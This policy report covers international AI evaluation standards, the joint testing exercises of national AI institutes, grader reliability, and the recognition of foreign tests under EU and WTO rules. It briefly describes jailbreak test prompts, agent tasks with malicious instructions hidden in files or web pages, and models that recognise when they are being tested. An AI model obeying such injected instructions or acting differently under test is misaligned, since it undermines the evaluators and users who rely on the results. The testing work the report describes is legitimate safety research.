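Regional bodies can also be slow to write standards. The European Union's AI Act relies on standards to give companies a practical way to meet its requirements. In May 2023 the European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, to write them by April 2025. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, took on the work and missed the deadline.

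The first draft that JTC 21 wrote specifically for the Act went out for public enquiry in October 2025. It covered quality management in companies that provide AI systems. The same month, CEN and CENELEC agreed to let the delayed drafts skip the final vote if they passed the enquiry. The committee approved its first standard for the Act in 2026, roughly three years after the Commission's request.

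JTC 21 missed its legal deadline even though it had far fewer members than SC 42 and a powerful customer waiting for the result. One likely reason is that its standards can have legal effect, which gives companies and governments more incentive to argue about each sentence. NIST has neither a large membership nor this legal burden, but it still took 16 months to publish its first Zero Draft. A small group has fewer people to persuade, but it still has to solve the technical problems.

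The delay in the European standards caused a problem because the AI Act had already set dates for its rules to apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's main rules for high-risk systems, partly because the standards were not ready. A government that plans to refer to SC 42's work in a law would face the same problem if it set the date before the standard was finished.

### Ten doublings

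A delay matters more the faster models improve in the meantime. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tracks this improvement with a measure called the time horizon. METR estimates how long a skilled person would take to complete each of a set of tasks, most of them in software. A model with a one-hour time horizon succeeds at about half of the tasks that would take that person an hour, however quickly the model itself works.

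In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. If the horizon doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/d) in t months. The table below applies this formula to several standards processes. Its last column uses a doubling time of seven months, the slower end of the range cited by the UN's scientific panel.

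| Process | Length | Growth at 3.6 months per doubling | Growth at 7 months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Network's guidance, from its December 2025 meeting to July 2026 | 7 months | About 4 times | 2 times |
| SC 42 adopting an outside document, formal steps only | 7 months | About 4 times | 2 times |
| ITU F.748.44, from registration to approval | 9 months | About 6 times | About 2.4 times |
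| A full ISO/IEC standard that takes 36 months | 36 months | 1,024 times | About 35 times |

At METR's rate, a 36-month project spans ten doublings. If the best model had a one-hour horizon when the experts started writing, the best model when they finished would have a horizon of 1,024 hours, or about six months of full-time human work. The Network's seven months span about two doublings. Even at the slower rate, the horizon would grow 35-fold over 36 months, compared with fourfold or less over seven months, and that gap is large enough to support the case for small coalitions.

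The comparison is still unfair to SC 42. The Network's document covers much less than a full standard would, and it doesn't need the votes of dozens of countries. The Network could also build on NIST's draft, whereas SC 42's 36 months include writing the text. And 36 months is a limit, so a committee with a good first draft could finish much sooner.

In another way, the comparison makes SC 42 look faster than it is, because the 36 months leave out the proposal vote, any preliminary stage, and the time between final approval and publication. Part 3 of the testing series shows that even a shorter type of document can take longer than 36 months from start to finish.

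The ITU's nine months also suggest that speed depends at least as much on what a body is writing, and how it approves the text, as on how many countries belong to it. The ITU has 194 member states and finished almost as quickly as the Network, which has ten, but it was writing a less demanding kind of document and used a procedure that doesn't ask every member for a vote.

### What goes out of date

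The table measures how much models change while people write a standard, but not how much of the standard becomes wrong as a result.

A rule that testers must report the uncertainty of a score could still be useful if a committee took three years to write it, because the calculation is the same whether the tasks take a person one hour or 1,000 hours. Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 tasks chosen at random from a much larger collection. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 4.9 percentage points, so a 95 percent confidence interval runs from roughly 50 to 70 percent. A model that scores 65 percent on another 100 tasks may not be any better.

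A standard that names a specific benchmark, by contrast, could be out of date by the time it is published. If SC 42 had started a 36-month project in 2023 to adopt GPQA Diamond (the science test cited by the UN panel) as the standard measure of scientific ability, the best models would have been scoring close to full marks when the standard came out. The committee could revise the standard, and the new ISO/IEC rules allow work on a revision to begin while the original is still at the enquiry stage. But the revision would go through much of the same process, and models might pass the new test before the revision was finished.

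Thresholds have a slightly different problem. Suppose the best model now has a one-hour horizon on hacking tasks, and governments decide that developers should add safeguards once a model reaches eight hours. If hacking ability follows METR's rate for software tasks, models will reach the threshold after three doublings, or about 11 months, when a full standard might still be a working draft. The threshold could still be correct when the standard came out two years later, because a model with an eight-hour horizon would still be dangerous, but the standard would be too late for the first models to reach the threshold. Better defences might also have made the threshold too strict by then.

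Instructions for capability elicitation also become outdated quickly when they name particular tools or settings. In 2023 a tester might have specified one carefully written prompt. For an agent that works for hours, the tester has to decide which programs and how much computing power it can use, and when to stop the run. A general rule that testers should try hard to find the model's best performance and record what they tried would still apply.

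General methods can also become outdated. A rule to run every task ten times is practical when a run takes a minute, but may not be when an agent works for days. A method that assumes models behave normally during tests would fail with models that can recognise a test. Such changes come less often than new benchmarks, so a committee can probably handle them by revising the document every few years, provided it doesn't wait five years to review it.

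Slow procedure does the least harm to standards for companies and testers. An auditor should be independent of the company being audited, and someone should have the authority to delay a dangerous release, however capable the model is. Shared terms and a standard reporting format also stay useful for a long time. But if testers lack a common format for three years, their results from those years will be hard to compare. The Network's guidance can fill part of that gap while SC 42 works on a longer-lasting document.

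The argument that universal bodies are too slow is strong for task collections, detailed elicitation settings and capability thresholds, but much weaker for definitions, statistical rules, reporting formats, management systems and the competence of testers. Red teaming and tests of agents fall in between, and a Technical Specification, revised often, is probably the best that SC 42 can offer for them.

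The ISO/IEC rules also contain a model for pairing a standard that changes slowly with material that changes quickly. Some standards describe how to assign identification codes but don't list the codes. ISO or IEC appoints a separate organisation, called a registration authority, to assign the codes and maintain the list, so the committee doesn't have to vote on each new one. SC 42 could similarly set the requirements for a good hacking task and leave another body to replace the tasks. It would still have to choose that body, and the ISO/IEC rules describe a sole registration authority as having "a de facto monopoly". Countries that agreed on the standard might therefore still disagree about who should maintain the tasks.

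## Whether institutes that test together get comparable results

Two laboratories can follow the same standard and use the same tasks but still give an AI model different scores. The best evidence on why comes from the Network, whose members have tested models together three times and published detailed reports.

The Network began in November 2024 with the same ten members it has today. China is not a member. South Korea's institute, Korea AISI, recorded that the Network had no settled chair from the Paris AI summit in February 2025 until July. In December 2025 the members dropped "safety" from the Network's name, and UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* describes a new focus on the science behind evaluations. The United Kingdom coordinates the Network in 2026.

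In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of the joint exercises and noted what each institute did. They found no published exercise after July 2025.

| Exercise | Models | What the institutes tested | Languages | Who ran the models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Maths, reading and general knowledge | 14 for general knowledge | US, UK, Singapore |
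| Multilingual, February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | Responses to harmful requests; a separate part on hacking | 10 | Singapore; Japan and Australia for one language each; UK for hacking |
| Agents, July 2025 | Two as agents, two more for hacking, all unnamed | Fraud, leaks of sensitive information, hacking | 9 | Singapore, UK, Australia, EU, France, South Korea |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes a "proof-of-concept" pilot in which three institutes tested one model on three public benchmarks. The American institute ran the general knowledge questions, on which the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili. Korea AISI concluded from the pilot that testing in many languages was feasible and that the institutes needed to align their methods.

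The later exercises involved more institutes, but Adan and colleagues found that the leaders still ran the main tests. Most of the published differences are therefore between languages or models, and they provide only limited evidence about differences between institutes.

### Harmful requests in ten languages

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the multilingual exercise. The full set had 699 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking (tricks that get a model to ignore its rules). Members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages, though some languages had only part of the set.

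To align the settings, Singapore did some trial runs and then fixed the temperature (which controls how random a model's output is), the length limits and the computing environment itself. It ran the tests in all ten languages on its own software, Moonshot, and sent the responses to the other institutes with a grading guide and a score calculator. A response was acceptable if it was relevant and did not enable harm.

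One model gave acceptable responses 85.1 percent of the time on average, and the other 73.7 percent. Results in every language were within about 10 to 15 percent of the English result. Jailbreaking was the weakest category, particularly outside English.

Japan and Australia repeated the tests in Japanese and Mandarin on their own systems. They kept Singapore's settings but used a slightly different computing environment to see whether the difference affected the results. Repeated runs in English and Japanese seemed consistent enough for the institutes to base their main results on a single run.

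Japan's own figures are a reason for some caution about this. In its run, jailbreaking prompts in Japanese succeeded against one model 63.7 percent of the time, so the model resisted about 36 percent of them. In the main results, Japanese was one of three languages in which at least one model responded acceptably to about 50 percent of such prompts. The comparison is loose because the 50 percent is a rounded figure for three languages. The gap of roughly 14 points could come from the grading, since people had the final say on the main results while Japan graded its own run automatically. It could also come from the computing environment or the rounding.

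### When the graders disagree

An AI model graded each response before people checked it. The model and the people disagreed most often in Japanese (18.9 percent of cases), Telugu (15.0 percent) and Mandarin (10.6 percent). In four of the ten languages, they disagreed in 5 percent of cases or fewer.

The most common cause was a response that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway. In one prompt, the user asked whether they could run a DNA test on a named man's hair. The model explained what the test would need and recommended consulting a lawyer. The AI grader accepted the response because of the warning, but the human grader thought the amount of detail encouraged the user to go ahead.

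Japan's institute compared human and AI grading on 400 responses from one model. People found 81 unacceptable. The AI grader caught 41 of these, missed the other 40, and never rejected a response that people had accepted. Its errors all went in one direction, which an overall rate of disagreement wouldn't show. An institute that relied on the AI grader would have reported that about 10 percent of the responses were unacceptable, while one that relied on people would have reported 20 percent.

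How often human graders disagree with the AI depends on what the institute counts. The main results give a disagreement rate of 8.3 percent for French. France's institute reported that its graders disagreed with the AI in 3 percent of cases about whether a response was acceptable, and in 8 percent about whether it was a refusal.

Human reviewers also disagreed. South Korea used four reviewers, who sometimes differed sharply, and some changed their minds when they saw a response again. In another case, a model gave similar advice in English and French on disabling copyright protection. The English grader thought it too vague to be useful, while the French grader thought it detailed enough to act on.

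Some of these differences would remain even if the grading were perfect. Canada's institute judged the Cantonese responses under Canadian law and found that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested anything, because Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada. In a request about handwriting, a Malay translator replaced "forge" with a word that means "copy", which made the request sound more innocent. A standard could fix the translation, but copyright law would still differ between countries.

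Vij and colleagues found that when a model's English and non-English responses to the same prompt got different verdicts, more than 80 percent of cases were due to real differences between the responses rather than the graders' opinions.

### Agents that fail safely by accident

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports on the exercise with AI agents, in which every member except the United States took part. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks, which had 156 tasks in each language. Some tasks were openly malicious. Others were harmless, but the agent came across a malicious instruction hidden in a file or web page. A third group contained tasks that were easy to handle carelessly, such as posting a list of tweets, one of which contained a password.

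The agents used simulated tools, so the tests involved no real money. Singapore again ran the main tests on Moonshot. France tried a different model and rewrote the AI grader's instructions, while South Korea varied the model's temperature and size.

On average, one agent passed 46 percent of the tasks and the other passed 23 percent. Both scores were far below those in the multilingual exercise, but that exercise used different tasks and models. The institutes used two AI graders this time and kept the AI verdicts on a separate sheet so they wouldn't influence the human graders. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the human graders in 15 to 36 percent of cases and the other in 23 to 41 percent.

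The gaps were generally largest in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The AI graders were usually more lenient than people, but both were stricter in Mandarin. An institute therefore can't correct for its AI grader by taking the same number of points off every score.

The meaning of a pass also varied. Both agents resisted hidden malicious instructions better in Farsi than in English. Canada's institute looked at what the agents had done and concluded that this was because they were worse at following Farsi instructions and using the translated tools. It expects them to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

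In the same report, Canada's institute put an agent's English pass rate at 57.1 percent and France's put it at 60 percent. The difference is about five tasks, and it may come from how each institute treated tasks that the graders couldn't score.

### Which settings changed the hacking scores

The hacking tests are more useful for comparing institutes, because the UK's institute, Australia's institute and the EU's AI Office all ran the models themselves. They tested two open models, which Seah and colleagues call E and F, on two public puzzle sets, Cybench (40 tasks) and Intercode (79 tasks).

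The three institutes first agreed on a baseline with a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts at each task, the same two programming tools, and a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes). Each institute then changed one setting at a time while keeping the others fixed.

Most of the changes made little difference. Rewording the instructions had no significant effect, nor did removing one of the tools, since the agents usually found a workaround. Model E had often run out of tokens on Cybench, but raising the limit to 5 million hardly helped because the model tended to waste the extra tokens repeating failed plans. A stronger model might have used them better.

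The choice of benchmark mattered most. With the standard instructions, Model E solved about 68 percent of the hacking tasks in Intercode and 11 percent of those in Cybench. Two institutes could therefore both truthfully report that they had tested "hacking ability" and still get very different scores.

Model E's average score on Intercode fell by about 39 percent as the temperature rose from 0.55 to 1.15, while Model F's hardly changed. (The summary at the end of the report swaps the two models' names, but the detailed results are clear.) Model F's score probably held steady because other settings prevented the model from picking very improbable words. Two institutes could therefore report the same temperature and still have run a model differently if their other settings differed.

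Chance also affected the results a lot. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts but not others, and Model E did the same with 39. Uncertainty in the results fell over the first five attempts but barely changed after that.

Some of the tasks were faulty. One had the wrong file name in its instructions ("encrypt.txt" instead of "encrypt.py"), which directly caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another needed a file from the internet that the test machine couldn't reach, and both models failed it every time. The institutes found signs of such technical problems in 40 percent of Model F's failures and 13 percent of Model E's. A laboratory that corrected the file name would have got a higher score from the same model, and might not have thought to report the correction as a change of settings.

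### Measuring the difference between laboratories

Ten attempts in one laboratory show how much results vary within that laboratory. They don't show how much a second laboratory's results would differ. Specialists in measurement treat these as separate sources of variation and combine them as follows:

s_R² = s_r² + s_L²

Here s_r is the typical variation between repeated tests in one laboratory, s_L is the typical variation between laboratories, and s_R is the total. Suppose repeated scores from one institute vary by 2 percentage points and institutes differ from each other by 5. The total is √(4 + 25), or about 5.4 points. If every institute averaged four times as many tests, the variation within each institute would fall to 1 point, but the total would still be about 5.1.

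To measure s_L, each institute would have to set up the same test from written instructions, on its own machines, and have its own staff grade the results. The baseline runs for the hacking tests came closest, but they involved only three institutes and two models. The institutes also coordinated their setups beforehand, which was sensible for a research project but probably removed some of the differences that would have appeared between independent laboratories.

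So far, the Network has much better evidence on why results differ than on how much they differ between institutes. Its members would agree, since the multilingual and agent exercises were both meant mainly to improve test methods.

### The July 2026 guidance, step by step

The Network's *Best Practice: Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is meant for evaluators other than the developer. Many of its recommendations would have prevented problems in the joint exercises.

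The tester has to write down the purpose of a test and decide whether the test should predict real-world outcomes, such as successful attacks, or measure a more abstract ability.

The Network recommends that testers choosing a benchmark read some of its tasks by hand, which might have caught the wrong file name. It also recommends checking that the tasks are varied, that there are enough of them to detect a real difference, and that a human score is available where a comparison would help. Without a human score, it is hard to know whether 10 percent is a good result.

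Testers need to justify using an AI grader. The Network warns that automation favours abilities that are easy to score over those the tester cares about. It asks testers to compare the AI grader with human graders on a representative sample of responses. Japan's 400 responses show why this comparison is needed, although a sample in one language would not be enough for a test in ten languages.

Testers who compare models should grade them all the same way, but the Network gives testers more freedom over prompts. A prompt that suits one model may make another look worse than it is.

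The Network asks testers to record every capability elicitation setting they tried, including the ones they rejected. They should also record how much reasoning they allowed the model and which company's servers it ran on. The same model can perform noticeably differently on two providers' servers, for example because one provider has compressed it to save money. Outputs can also vary between runs, even at a temperature of zero.

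The recommendations on logging are probably the most useful for comparing institutes. Testers should keep the full inputs and outputs, the AI grader's own records, the versions of the model and of the test code, and all the settings. They should label each run as a trial or a final test, so that nobody confuses the two.

Finally, testers should look for errors while the test is running. They should read transcripts, especially of failed attempts, and check whether the model found the answers online or showed that it had detected that it was being tested. If the scores are far from the developer's published scores, testers should find out why.

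### One model, two scores

An invented example shows what the guidance can and can't fix. Two institutes test the same model on the same 100 hacking tasks. With ordinary settings, the model has a 0.9 probability of solving each of the 40 easy tasks on any attempt and a 0.3 probability for each of the 40 medium tasks. It never solves the 20 hard ones.

Institute A uses these settings and reports the average result of a single attempt. Institute B first improves its prompt on a separate set of tasks, which raises the probability for medium tasks to 0.5. It also gives the model a larger token limit, after which the model solves ten of the hard tasks with a probability of 0.2. Institute B then counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the expected numbers of solved tasks are:

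| Tasks | Institute A, average attempt | Institute B, average attempt | Institute B, any of five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 36 | 36 | 40 |
| 40 medium | 12 | 20 | 38.8 |
| 20 hard | 0 | 2 | 6.7 |
| Total | 48 | 58 | 85.5 |

Institute A reports a score of 48 percent and Institute B about 85 percent for the same model, and neither has made a mistake. If both governments wanted developers to hold back any model that scored above 60 percent, this model would be held back only in Institute B's country.

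About 27 of the 37 points between the two scores come from the rule for counting successes, and the guidance can deal with this part. If Institute B kept a log of every attempt, Institute A could work out B's average in a few minutes and get 58 percent. If B published only its final score, A would have to repeat the whole test.

The other ten points come from the better prompt and the larger token limit. Under the guidance, each institute could justify its settings by its purpose. Institute A might want to know what an ordinary user would get from the model, and Institute B what a patient attacker could get. They would have to agree on which of these to measure before their scores could match, so a threshold needs to specify the elicitation and the scoring rule as well as the number.

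### Whether the guidance is a standard

Besides agents, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, the guidance leaves out:

- building new evaluations;
- testing safeguards, including by attacking the model;
- having experts judge whether a model can do specialised work;
- measuring how likely a model is to behave in a certain way;
- open-world evaluations, a newer method that is still developing.

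Most of the Network's joint testing falls under these exclusions. The multilingual exercise tested safeguards, and the last exercise tested agents. The guidance fits the simple benchmarks of the 2024 pilot much better. This is understandable, since the members had more experience with such tests and expect new evaluators to start with them. The Network refers readers to other guidance for agents.

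The guidance is a standard in the broad sense of an agreed document on how to run and score evaluations. It would be hard to use for conformity assessment, though, because an auditor needs requirements that a tester either meets or fails, and most of the guidance consists of things testers "should consider". Two institutes could both follow it carefully and still report scores ten points apart.

The guidance also sets no limit on how far two competent laboratories may differ. A buyer of a factory scale can ask how large its error might be, but the Network can't yet give such a figure for an AI test because it would first have to measure s_L. Without that figure, a government that received a surprising result from a foreign institute could not tell whether it was within the normal range. The G7's digital ministers want to work with the Network on comparable risk assessments, and measuring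 s_L would be a useful place to start.

The Network's members also agree only partly on how to report results. UK AISI lists several points of agreement, such as describing each evaluation separately and making the main findings clear to non-specialists. But participants in the Network's 2025 discussions could not agree on how flexible a reporting template should be. A strict template would make results easier to compare but might not suit every kind of test.

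Cost is another obstacle. The Network leaves open whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice. In a paper summarised by UK AISI, France's institute suggests starting with light tests and going further only if they reveal something that could affect a decision. This would save small institutes a lot of money. But if a richer institute ran the full test on the same model, the two could reach different conclusions simply because one had stopped earlier.

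### Access by permission

All the models named in the Network's reports have public weights, so the institutes did not have to ask developers for access. This made the joint exercises possible, but the exercises provide little evidence about the hardest case, testing a frontier model before its release. In that case, the developer decides which institutes may test the model, when they may do so, and whether they can examine more than its answers. The Network's guidance does not oblige developers to grant access.

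The US government showed this weakness when it asked developers not to give Britain's institute early access to their models. The institute is an important member of the Network. It has led part of every joint exercise and is this year's coordinator. The government reversed its request in October 2026, which was good for the Network, but access that depends on goodwill could be at risk again after the next disagreement.

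Unequal access also makes results harder to compare. Suppose the American institute tests a model with its safeguards off a month before release, while the British institute can test only the public version. Their scores would differ even if they used identical tasks, prompts and graders. The British result would also come too late to delay the release.

Within the Network, some members depend on others for access. Adan and colleagues found no record of Canada or Kenya running a model in any of the exercises. Kenya's institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation for the agent exercise, but Singapore ran them on its own platform and graded them with its own instruments. A lack of money can't be the whole explanation, because Canada is rich. The records don't show whether either country wanted to run models, and both may have been happy to specialise.

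Adan and colleagues recommend that every participant have direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. Their main reason is independence, but this would also help with comparability. If ten institutes ran the same test themselves, the Network could finally estimate how much their results differ. Kiswahili speakers would also have more control over grading in their language, which was among those where the AI graders were least reliable.

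Some members have made arrangements in pairs, the United Kingdom with Canada and Japan with South Korea. A pair can agree on details faster than a group of ten, and two institutes are enough for a first comparison between laboratories. Canada could learn a lot from the United Kingdom, which has run models in every exercise. Japan and South Korea share a problem, since Japanese and Korean were among the languages with the weakest protection against jailbreaking in the multilingual exercise.

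However, working in pairs is a slow way to connect a network of ten. Neither of these pairs includes the United States, where companies build most of the closed frontier models. The partners can compare methods and share what they learn, but they still need a developer's permission to test a closed model before its release.

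## Whether a test done in one country counts in another

If a developer lets two national institutes test its model and both get the same score, a third government may still want to run its own test. The earlier tests save the developer time only if that government has agreed to rely on them. Governments worked out such agreements for ordinary goods long ago, but they have very little in place for frontier models.

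### How a foreign test becomes acceptable

When a company makes a radio transmitter in Japan and sells it in Germany, German regulators will rely on a Japanese laboratory's test only if the laboratory used a method they accept. That method usually comes from a published standard.

The laboratory also has to be competent. ISO/IEC 17025, the general standard for testing laboratories, requires impartial and trained staff, suitable equipment, methods that the laboratory has shown to work, and an estimate of the uncertainty in its results. An accreditation body, usually a national organisation, checks the laboratory against this standard and lists the tests that the accreditation covers. A laboratory accredited to test radio emissions is not thereby accredited to test food.

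If the regulators want a certificate as well as a test report, they need a certifier that an accreditation body has checked. A certifier of AI management systems has to meet ISO/IEC 42006, which supplements the general rules for certifiers with requirements specific to AI, such as what auditors need to know about the technology.

Finally, somebody has to agree to recognise the result. Governments can sign a mutual recognition agreement, as they did for computer security under the Common Criteria. They can also accept foreign results without asking for anything in return, or rely on accreditation bodies that have agreed to trust each other. A World Trade Organization booklet (WTO, 2014) includes an "indicative list" of such approaches. The IEC also runs its own schemes. According to *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023), the IEC's assessors review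 each other's work, and countries may not repeat a test, which stops them from using extra tests for political ends.

"Mutual recognition" can mean two different kinds of agreement. In the traditional kind, a Japanese laboratory tests a transmitter against European rules, so Germany trusts the tester but keeps its own requirements. In the more ambitious kind, Germany would accept any transmitter that met Japanese rules. For AI, the more ambitious kind means accepting another government's judgement about how much risk is tolerable.

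Frontier models have almost none of the arrangements that let a test of the transmitter count in another country. The Network's guidance is the closest thing to a common method, but two institutes can follow it carefully and still get different scores. An accreditation body could in principle accredit a laboratory for a hacking test, but the laboratory would have to state how uncertain its results were, and the Network hasn't yet measured how much results vary between institutes. No published agreement commits one government to accept another's test of a frontier model.

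Frontier models also change more often than transmitters do. A factory can make the same transmitter for years, so one test covers thousands of units. But an AI developer may change a model's weights, safeguards or tools a few weeks after a test and keep the same product name. A useful certificate would have to identify the exact version and settings tested, and governments would have to agree on which changes require a new test.

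### What the EU accepts

The European Union's AI Act has detailed rules on whose tests count, but it treats frontier models and "high-risk" systems separately. High-risk systems have sensitive uses, such as recognising faces or controlling part of a medical device. General-purpose models have their own chapter, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations.

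The strongest evidence of compliance a company can offer in the EU is that it followed a harmonised standard, which is a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. Following one creates a legal presumption of compliance. An ISO/IEC standard has this effect only if the European standards bodies adopt it and the Commission lists it. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate issued in Japan is therefore useful evidence in the EU, but it doesn't create the presumption.

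Until a harmonised standard for frontier models exists, developers can rely on the code of practice for general-purpose AI. The European Commission says the code's safety chapter is relevant only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The code's drafters assumed there would be 5 to 15 such companies.

The code is fairly open to foreign testers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a summary by an American non-profit, explains that developers must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models unless they have already shown that a comparable model is safe or can't find evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators need technical expertise and strict security, and developers must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards. The summary mentions no condition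 on nationality, so an American or Japanese evaluator could presumably qualify.

The code's text, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, also says that developers need not duplicate assessments that are "still appropriate" to the risks. They may also be able to rely on international standards that cover the same ground. A developer can therefore submit a good American test in Europe, but the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, doesn't have to find it sufficient.

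Under the European Commission's *Article 39*, the Act also lets an assessor from outside the EU do the work of a "notified body", an organisation that an EU country has designated to assess products. The assessor's home country must have an agreement with the EU, and the assessor must meet the EU's requirements for notified bodies or "ensure an equivalent level of compliance". A recital in Springlex's *Article 39 Conformity assessment bodies of third countries* links this to the EU's WTO commitments and calls for the Commission to pursue mutual recognition agreements. This is the traditional kind of recognition, in which the EU would, for example, trust a Japanese tester to apply EU rules.

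A mutual recognition agreement wouldn't help with frontier models. Under the EU's AI Act, notified bodies assess high-risk systems, and there is no certificate for general-purpose models. If the EU and Japan signed an agreement, a Japanese laboratory would still have no such certificate to issue.

Many high-risk systems don't need a notified body either. A company selling software to rank job applicants, for example, assesses its own product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, lists the types of system for which countries can designate notified bodies. They include AI in regulated products and biometric systems that identify people remotely, sort them into categories or recognise their emotions.

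The July amendments changed some of the dates that matter for foreign tests and left others alone:

| Rule | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Agreements on foreign assessors possible | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Requirements for high-risk uses, such as biometrics and hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
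| Requirements for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

EU lawmakers blamed the delay on late national assessment systems as well as late standards. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 39* notes that foreign assessors could have gained authority from August 2025. Because of the delay, however, the requirements they would check don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest. This at least gives the Commission time to negotiate agreements.

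The amendments also make the AI Office responsible for any required outside assessment of a high-risk system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. This doesn't cover AI in regulated products. The Commission must hire a notified body to do the assessment, and the company pays. An American company selling face recognition built on its own model would therefore apply to the Commission. The new text doesn't specify whether the Commission could hire a foreign assessor authorised under an agreement.

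### One developer in three markets

A hypothetical California company sells the same frontier model in the EU, Japan and the United States. The table shows what it could do with its existing evidence in December 2026.

| Evidence | EU | Japan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own hacking test, with full logs | Can support its case under the code; the AI Office may disagree | Voluntary evidence for buyers and government | Voluntary at federal level; California requires large developers to publish summaries of their risk assessments |
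| A report by an independent evaluator | Can meet the code's requirement if the evaluator qualifies | Voluntary evidence | Voluntary; California requires large developers to disclose the role of outside evaluators |
| A test by a government institute | Useful evidence with no automatic legal effect | Same | Same |
| An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Evidence of good management; no presumption of compliance | Buyers may ask for it | Buyers may ask for it |

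The company could run one thorough hacking test and use the results in all three markets. It can do this in Japan and the United States mainly because neither national government requires a frontier model to pass a test before sale, and Japan's 2025 AI law relies on guidance and cooperation. If both countries introduced compulsory tests without recognising each other's results, the company would have to repeat more tests than it does now.

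It should also plan its test to satisfy the most demanding reader. Under the code, EU evaluators may need the version with the fewest safeguards, while an American bank may care more about the version it can buy. Testing both versions and keeping every log would cost more at first, but probably less than starting again for each market.

The EU has had mutual recognition agreements with the United States since 1998 and with Japan since 2002. The agreements cover particular sectors, such as telecoms equipment, so negotiators would have to add a section for AI. They could begin with biometric systems, which will at least have an EU certificate to recognise.

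### International standards in trade law

The WTO agreement on technical barriers to trade limits how governments can use product rules to keep out imports. The WTO's *Technical barriers to trade* says the agreement "strongly encourages" members to base their measures on international standards, but the treaty itself is stricter. A government making a compulsory product rule "shall use" a relevant international standard as a basis if one exists or is nearly finished, unless it would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate aim. A similar duty covers testing and certification procedures.

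Governments also benefit from following an international standard. If a rule has a legitimate aim, such as safety, and follows the standard, the rule is presumed under the agreement to create no unnecessary obstacle to trade. A country that complains about the rule then has to prove that it does.

The question of whose standards count as international therefore matters. The treaty defines an international body as one whose membership is "open to the relevant bodies of at least all Members" of the WTO. In 2000 a committee of all WTO members agreed on six principles for writing international standards:

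- transparency, so that outsiders can see what is under discussion and comment in time;
- openness to all WTO members without discrimination;
- impartiality and consensus, so that the process doesn't favour one country or supplier;
- effectiveness and relevance to real regulatory and market needs;
- coherence with the work of other standards bodies;
- attention to the difficulties that developing countries have in taking part.

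### The tuna ruling

A dispute about tuna shows how strictly WTO judges have read "open". The United States set rules for the "dolphin-safe" label that excluded most Mexican tuna. Mexico argued that the United States should have based its rules on the definition used by an international dolphin conservation programme that both countries belonged to.

A WTO panel agreed with Mexico that the programme was an international standards body, but the Appellate Body reversed that finding in May 2012. New countries could join only if the existing members invited them by consensus. Mexico called the invitation a "formality". The judges replied that this would be true only if a country automatically received an invitation once it expressed interest, and Mexico hadn't shown that.

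The judges also held that a body must be open at every stage of writing a standard, so admitting new members after the text is finished isn't enough. Entry rules that put some countries at a disadvantage in practice also count against the body, even if they look neutral.

(Mexico still won part of the case, because the judges found that the American labelling rule discriminated against its tuna.)

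A trade law blog post, *Tuna* (2012), pointed out that the WTO would fail this test, because countries have to negotiate to join. A very literal reading could also exclude the main standards bodies, ISO and the ITU, because Taiwan belongs to the WTO but to neither of them. In practice, governments treat ISO and ITU standards as international.

### A standard from the G7 or the Network

The G7 would clearly fail the tuna test because it has seven members and no procedure for joining. The Network admits countries by invitation, so it would fail too unless it could show that any interested country is automatically invited. WAICO would also fail if its members could turn an applicant away.

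If a G7 standard failed the test, Japan could still write it into law, but it would have to defend the rule on its merits if another country complained. Brazil would have no WTO duty to use the G7 text. If SC 42 later published a relevant standard, G7 governments would have to base their product rules on it or explain why it wouldn't work.

The ITU's benchmark for foundation models has a much better claim to be an international standard than the Network's guidance, although the guidance helps testers more in finding out what a model can really do. A government requiring a hacking test wouldn't have to use the ITU document, because none of the headings in it mention dangerous abilities. But a government that compared models' general reasoning without using the ITU document might have to explain why.

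The Network could improve its position by admitting any WTO member that asked. It would have to choose any conditions carefully, because requiring a secure laboratory might sound neutral but would exclude most poor countries. A second level of membership for countries that only use test results would not help unless those countries could also take part in writing the guidance.

The United States would find it hard to argue against this reading of "open", because its own lawyers argued successfully in 2012 that a body isn't open if countries can join only by invitation. Most of the coalitions that the US government and the AI companies have discussed since then are invitation-only.

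### Whether an AI model is a product

All of this depends on whether the WTO's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* covers AI models. The agreement applies to "all products, including industrial and agricultural products". It doesn't cover standards for services, although the ISO/IEC definitions it draws on do.

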